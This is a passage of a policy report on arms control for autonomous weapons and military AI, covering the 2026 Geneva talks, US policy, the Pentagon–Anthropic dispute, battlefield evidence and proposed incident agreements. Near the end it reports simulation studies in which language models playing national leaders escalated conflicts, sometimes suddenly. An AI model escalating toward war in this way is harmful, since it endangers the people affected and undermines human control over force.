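Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

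The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia also cited its 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

China's position is harder to classify. Since 2018, it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in a paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal ones that operate without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and can teach themselves abilities their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that finds and attacks a tank by itself but can be recalled would probably fall outside this description, so China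 could support the ban and keep building the autonomous weapons it considers useful.

On 21 November, the conference agreed, as a compromise, that a group of government experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. States will not decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until it is drafted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls this a softened agreement to extend the discussions for two more years. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant step forward.

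Since 2023, the experts had been asked to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and they now have to write the instrument itself. But they have already spent more than ten years on the subject, and any state can still refuse the result in 2028. The negotiators on laser weapons needed only about two years, but few armies valued those weapons.

### The Pentagon's own rules, and its dispute with Anthropic

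The main American rule on autonomous weapons is older than any of the international promises. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as systems that defend ships and bases against salvos too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent.

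The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The "appropriate" level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon rather than when it picks a target.

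The Political Declaration of 2023 largely turned existing US policy into an international text. With it, the United States asked other states to do what it already did, as it had with its anti-satellite pledge a year earlier. The declaration did not slow American plans. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers.

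In 2026, the Pentagon refused to let a supplier set any limits on its use of AI. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to add wording to its AI contracts that permits any lawful use. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using, wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

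Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

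This resistance, like Reagan's veto threat over anti-satellite tests, might suggest that the limit would have constrained someone. But the Pentagon said during the dispute that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it objected to a contractor deciding what the armed forces may do. Both explanations fit its conduct. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time, said its terms barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The directive leaves the required level of control to officials' judgment, so the department decides how strict that limit is.

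### What autonomous weapons have done in war

It is hard to establish whether a person chose the target of a strike. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a chip able to recognise vehicles, but not whether the operator had switched vehicle recognition on.

The case people cite most often comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to the Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and other weapons against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a drone had chosen a target by itself, or that such an attack had killed anyone, but many news reports called the episode the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

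In Ukraine, the evidence is strongest for partial autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres before impact. Manufacturers responded with software that steers the drone the rest of the way once the pilot has marked a target. Bondar (2025), in the CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half.

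A person still picks the target in those attacks. The evidence that drones have picked their own targets is thinner. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had found and attacked Russian vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. A company that sells drones has reason to advertise such abilities, and a government at war has reason to attribute them to its enemy. Still, jamming gives both armies a strong incentive to develop drones that can select targets, and the hardware is cheap. Campaigners at the Geneva conference said that armies had already used such drones in some instances but not widely, which fits the evidence.

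In the Middle East, the most important question has been how much of a check human approval provides. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, cited several anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, and a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

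If the officers are right, a person approved each strike, so the use of Lavender satisfied a promise of human involvement in the literal sense. It would also satisfy every version of the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described.

American forces also use AI to find targets. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that software had helped identify targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that month. During the 2026 war with Iran, the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools were helping his staff sort through data in seconds, but humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. No public record shows how long those humans took or how often they rejected the software's suggestions. Those figures would be much better evidence of human control than the statement that a person was involved.

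### Did the promises constrain anyone?

Most of the states that made these promises could have broken them, so their behaviour is more informative than that of countries with no means to attack a satellite. Weapons that choose targets without a person are decades old. By the 1990s, Israel had built the Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives onto any radar it detects, and had sold it to China. Software that recognises vehicles now runs on small commercial chips, so medium-sized armies and armed groups can use it too.

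States want some of the things these promises forbid much more than others. Handing a nuclear launch decision to software would bring a government little and could destroy it. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, but by most accounts its designers left the final step to a crew in a bunker. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use is therefore about as easy to keep as the ban on weapons tests on the Moon. On the battlefield, judging by the Ukrainian hit rates, an army would lose a great deal by giving up autonomy even in the final stage of an attack, and no major power has promised to do so.

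There is little sign that states changed their behaviour after making these promises. The United States had a policy on autonomous weapons ten years before the Political Declaration, and the Pentagon began its largest effort to buy autonomous systems in the same year as the declaration. Drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous since 2023. The promises may have had some effect inside governments that had no policy, since the declaration and the summit documents call for legal reviews, testing and training. That would be progress, but it would happen inside ministries, and outsiders have seen little of it. None of the promises requires a government to publish how it carries them out.

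No government is known to have cancelled a weapon, accepted a disadvantage in battle or punished an officer because of its promises about military AI. Records that might show such decisions are mostly secret, and the promises are too recent for archives to have opened. The clearest sacrifice so far came from a company, Anthropic, which went to court over a limit on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no wish to cross that limit, but it was willing to label Anthropic a security risk rather than write the limit into a contract.

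## Rules proposed for military AI on the older models

Most existing promises about military AI concern decisions inside a country's own command system, where rivals cannot see whether a promise is broken. Researchers have proposed other rules, most of which copy an older agreement. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Cold War confidence-building measures could serve as a model. The most developed proposal adapts the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

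### An incidents agreement for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas and could use a hotline to ask about odd behaviour.

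Besides the 1972 agreement, they drew on prize law, the rules European states developed for capturing ships in war. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) went long periods without contact with their governments, as an autonomous vessel may today.

The 1972 agreement worked partly because each navy could see what the other's ships did. That also holds for machines, since a rival can watch how a vessel behaves without reading its software. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists what a rival could and could not check. The main items are:

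| A rival can usually check | A rival usually cannot check |
|---|---|
| Position, course and speed | Whether software or a remote pilot is steering |
| Markings, lights and radio broadcasts | In what circumstances the vessel will fire |
| Whether some vessels carry weapons, and which | Whether a vessel carries nuclear weapons |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine meetings | Which state controls it, and how many more are nearby |

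The older rules leave gaps for uncrewed craft. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the Russian fighter that struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. CNAS wants the United States and its allies to announce their own rules first, then amend the American-Chinese encounter rules of 2014, and finally negotiate a fuller agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft and ban blinding an uncrewed vessel's navigation sensors. The American and Chinese militaries could discuss this at their regular maritime talks. *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they reviewed the 2014 rules there in May.

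Civilian rules could also help. Marine Link's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that in May the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first global safety code for autonomous commercial ships. Navies could build on the code, as they built the 1972 agreement on existing collision rules.

Two other parts of the proposal look weaker. Horowitz and Scharre suggested marking vessels with paint, lights or broadcasts to show how autonomous they are, but a state could mark its vessels falsely, and many vessels switch between remote control and autonomy. They also suggested closing some areas to autonomous systems, possibly including other countries' exclusive economic zones. The United States would probably refuse, because this would give China much of what it already wants, which is fewer American surveillance missions near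 its coast.

Such measures have had little study. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed its $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

### Two uncrewed vessels meet

On 15 June 2026, a 12-foot uncrewed boat owned by the American company Seasats came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer near the Philippines. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, report that the destroyer changed course and did not fire. They point out that no flag, hull name or identification broadcast proves who owns such a boat.

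A harder case would involve two uncrewed vessels. Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol vessel approach each other head-on at night in the South China Sea, each at 15 knots. They detect each other at 10 nautical miles, 20 minutes before they would meet. International collision rules require both to turn right. Ten minutes later, the American vessel turns right, but the Chinese one turns left, heads straight for it and accelerates to 30 knots. The vessels are now five nautical miles apart and closing at about 45 knots, so the operators on shore have less than seven minutes before a collision.

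The Americans have to decide whether a Chinese commander ordered the turn, the software failed, or China is testing how their vessel reacts. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system to learn its programming. If the Chinese operators gave no order, they have to work out whether their software failed or the Americans interfered with the Chinese vessel's navigation.

Under rules like those of 1972, both sides would know that the left turn was wrong, and the ban on mock attacks would give the Americans grounds for a complaint. Agreed signals would let the Chinese vessel broadcast its intended course. Both navies could bring their recordings to the annual review and check whether the same thing had happened before.

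Under the 1972 agreement, complaints go through naval attachés, which takes far longer than seven minutes. The agreement also relies on crews who can answer a radio call and want to avoid a fatal collision. A faulty vessel might broadcast one course and steer another.

CNAS therefore recommends a way for a state to signal that it has lost control of a vessel. The signal's usefulness depends on how often states send it falsely. Suppose that out of 100 such turns, 80 are faults and 20 are deliberate, and that operators send the signal in 72 of the 80 faults. If they also send it in 2 of the deliberate turns, 72 of the 74 signals, or 97 per cent, would come from real faults. If they send it in 18 of the deliberate turns, 72 of the 90 signals would, or 80 per cent, which is the likelihood of a fault the Americans would have assumed without a signal.

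A state that often sent false signals would lose the benefit of the signal when its own vessels really failed. That gives states a reason to signal honestly in routine encounters, but little reason to do so at the start of a war.

Unlike a ship's captain, the American operators can wait without risking the lives of a crew. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only if fired on first. If both sides followed it, the worst likely result here would be two damaged machines.

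The rule is much harder to follow when one of the vessels has a crew. Ukraine has used explosive drone boats against Russian warships, and the United States first used its own in combat in July 2026, against Iran. A destroyer captain who waits for a drone boat to attack first may lose the ship. Sinking the boat is also a smaller step than sinking a crewed vessel, as Altman and Rogoway note, so captains may do it often. An incidents agreement would therefore help most in encounters between uncrewed vessels and least when a small drone approaches a warship.

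Even a perfect record of past encounters has limits, because every vessel running the same software may share the same fault. A shared fault would help investigators, since it should recur in similar conditions. But if China replaced the software before the next review, reviewers could no longer use the record to predict how its vessels would behave.

### A line around nuclear launch decisions

The proposal to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches resembles the pledges of 1991, which neither side could fully check but both largely wanted to carry out. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that nuclear powers rule out any automatic trigger. They thought a rival's cheating would do relatively little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did.

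The exception is a state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. Automatic retaliation might reassure such a state, and Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that giving it up could make its leaders more likely to launch on an ambiguous warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to take risks with nuclear AI when they are confident their forces can survive a first strike. If so, better missile defences or submarine detection could weaken the promise even if nobody's view of AI changed.

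Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines and other launch platforms that return to base. In 2021 they knew of no state that had deployed one, so states would give up little by accepting the ban, although Russian officers had discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. CNAS supports a similar American-Chinese ban but lists nuclear payloads among the things a rival cannot readily verify. An expert it interviewed noted that the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships and aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

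Neither rule covers the warnings people act on, and the Lima statement doesn't either. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure by judging the report a false alarm. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) ask whether military AI systems can allow that kind of disobedience.

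### Notice of tests and shared safety methods

In 2023, OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the workshop's proposals, which include crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of what a model can do and how it fails, joint exercises in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and shared evaluation methods.

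These ideas have precedents in the missile launch notices that states send under the Hague Code of Conduct and in the joint American-Soviet space mission of 1975. A rival can check a launch notice because its radar can detect the missile. A rival could also check notice of a sea trial for uncrewed ships, but not a claim that a government had tested its targeting software for six months.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could publish how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do. They worry that countries will cut testing short for fear that others will deploy first. Openness could reduce that fear, but only if rivals believe what they read. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) uses the term "norm signalling" for states appearing to follow a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing their behaviour.

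Sharing safety methods can also help an enemy. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to share only the former. Their argument is more convincing for a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making than for a weapon, because a drone that identifies its targets more reliably is both safer and more effective. Horowitz and Scharre concede that better testing could strengthen an adversary. Before sharing such methods, a government has to decide whether it would rather a rival's weapons were reliable.

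### Weapons that choose human targets

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on most others. One model is the ban on poison gas, which gave armies a clear rule. Another is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which still allows anti-vehicle mines.

The treaty's distinction works because an anti-vehicle mine usually needs much more pressure to set it off than an anti-personnel mine does, and an inspector can measure that. But a drone that attacks trucks can carry the same camera and chip as one that attacks people, and its owner can change the target by loading new software. A truck also has a driver, so a ban on choosing human targets would not protect everyone the drone might kill.

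Scharre and Lamberth suggest getting round this problem by limiting features that outsiders can see. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or a machine steers them. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones. But both armies in Ukraine now depend on small armed drones, so banning them all would mean giving up far more than the ban on gas did in 1939.

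The mine treaty also shows that states may leave a ban when the weapon regains its value. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they wanted the option of mining their borders.

### What software hides

Rivals can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, but software leaves no such trace, and they cannot see whether a person approved a strike. Jamming offers a partial test, because a drone that keeps chasing a moving vehicle after losing its radio link must be steering itself. Even then, a pilot may have picked the vehicle before the link failed.

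Arms controllers have solved similar problems before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help invent equivalents for software. They concede that no existing tool for examining a neural network's inner workings gives evidence that all experts would accept.

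They also cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and a simulation is weak evidence of how a military system would behave. But the studies show why a government might want to check a rival's system before trusting an agreement that depends on it.

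One suggestion from Fujimoto and Benz is to limit the computing power that armed forces use for AI and to monitor it with tamper-resistant equipment. Computing power is easier to measure than intentions, but they present its link to military risk as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Such a limit might cover large command systems, but it would miss drones that use small commercial chips to recognise vehicles.

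Inspections are also weak because a state can update its software after the inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth think continuous monitoring, or building limits into the hardware, might eventually solve this. Rules about behaviour avoid part of the problem, since a rival judges each encounter as it happens. But a fleet that has followed the rules for years could receive new instructions the night before a war, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during the moratorium.

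The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz list three reasons states have been unable to add inspections to the convention: many governments and companies are involved, the knowledge is widespread, and most of the research also has civilian uses. All three apply to AI.

However, a rule can work even if the technology it covers has civilian uses. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, states could ban poison gas without banning chemistry, and the limits on submarines and bombers failed for reasons other than the civilian uses of engines. A ban on all military AI would be hopeless, partly because AI has no agreed definition, but a ban on a particular use might work.

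Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a different idea from 2025, relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole dominance through AI. This copies nuclear deterrence, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. Sabotage by cyber attack could also break the 2015 norm if it damaged a power grid.

### The value of speed

Speed may be the hardest advantage to give up. Horowitz and Scharre describe a future battle too fast for people to follow, in which an army that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. T − R in the earlier formula would then be very large, and no realistic chance of detection would be enough to sustain the promise. CNAS expects that in a large war, states would abandon any limits they had placed on their own lethal autonomous weapons.

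CNAS proposes regulating peacetime encounters, in which a few seconds' advantage matters less. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except those on nuclear weapons. This makes the rules easier to accept but also easier to drop in a crisis over Taiwan. CNAS admits that they might be of limited use in such a crisis, but hopes they would make one less likely.

The border agreements between India and China offer some evidence that rules can help even after relations break down. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs, and Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements' limits on firearms probably reduced deaths. Both sides had other reasons to avoid shooting, including nuclear weapons, so the agreements may explain only part of the restraint.

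Speed also carries a risk that even an ambitious army might want to limit. Horowitz and Scharre note that a government may be unable to recall autonomous weapons once it loses contact with them. The weapons could keep attacking after a ceasefire, and the enemy might see this as bad faith. A rule requiring them to stop after a fixed time would reduce that risk without slowing them in battle, though a rival could not check the timer.

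### A treaty, or something quicker

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots argue that voluntary rules are not enough. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments there held that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Under voluntary principles, each army decides how much control is enough. Delay also makes binding rules harder to agree on, because armies are less willing to give up a weapon once they have built their plans around it.

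Supporters of quicker measures make much the same case for them as Lipson did for informal agreements. Shoker and colleagues add that the Geneva talks cover only weapons, not other military uses of AI such as language models. The talks are also easy to stall. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

There is little evidence that treaty talks block these smaller steps. The United States launched its Political Declaration while the Geneva talks were under way, and in 1972 it signed the naval agreement at the same summit as a treaty limiting missile defences. Horowitz and Scharre say that confidence-building measures do not rule out arms control. The greater danger is that governments opposed to a treaty will cite voluntary measures as proof that nobody needs one.

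Treaty supporters could also leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty without Russia's consent, as they did for mines. It could set a standard for the states that joined and put some pressure on the rest, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. A rule for encounters between American and Chinese drones needs only those two governments to agree, and both already send officers to the meetings where they could discuss it.
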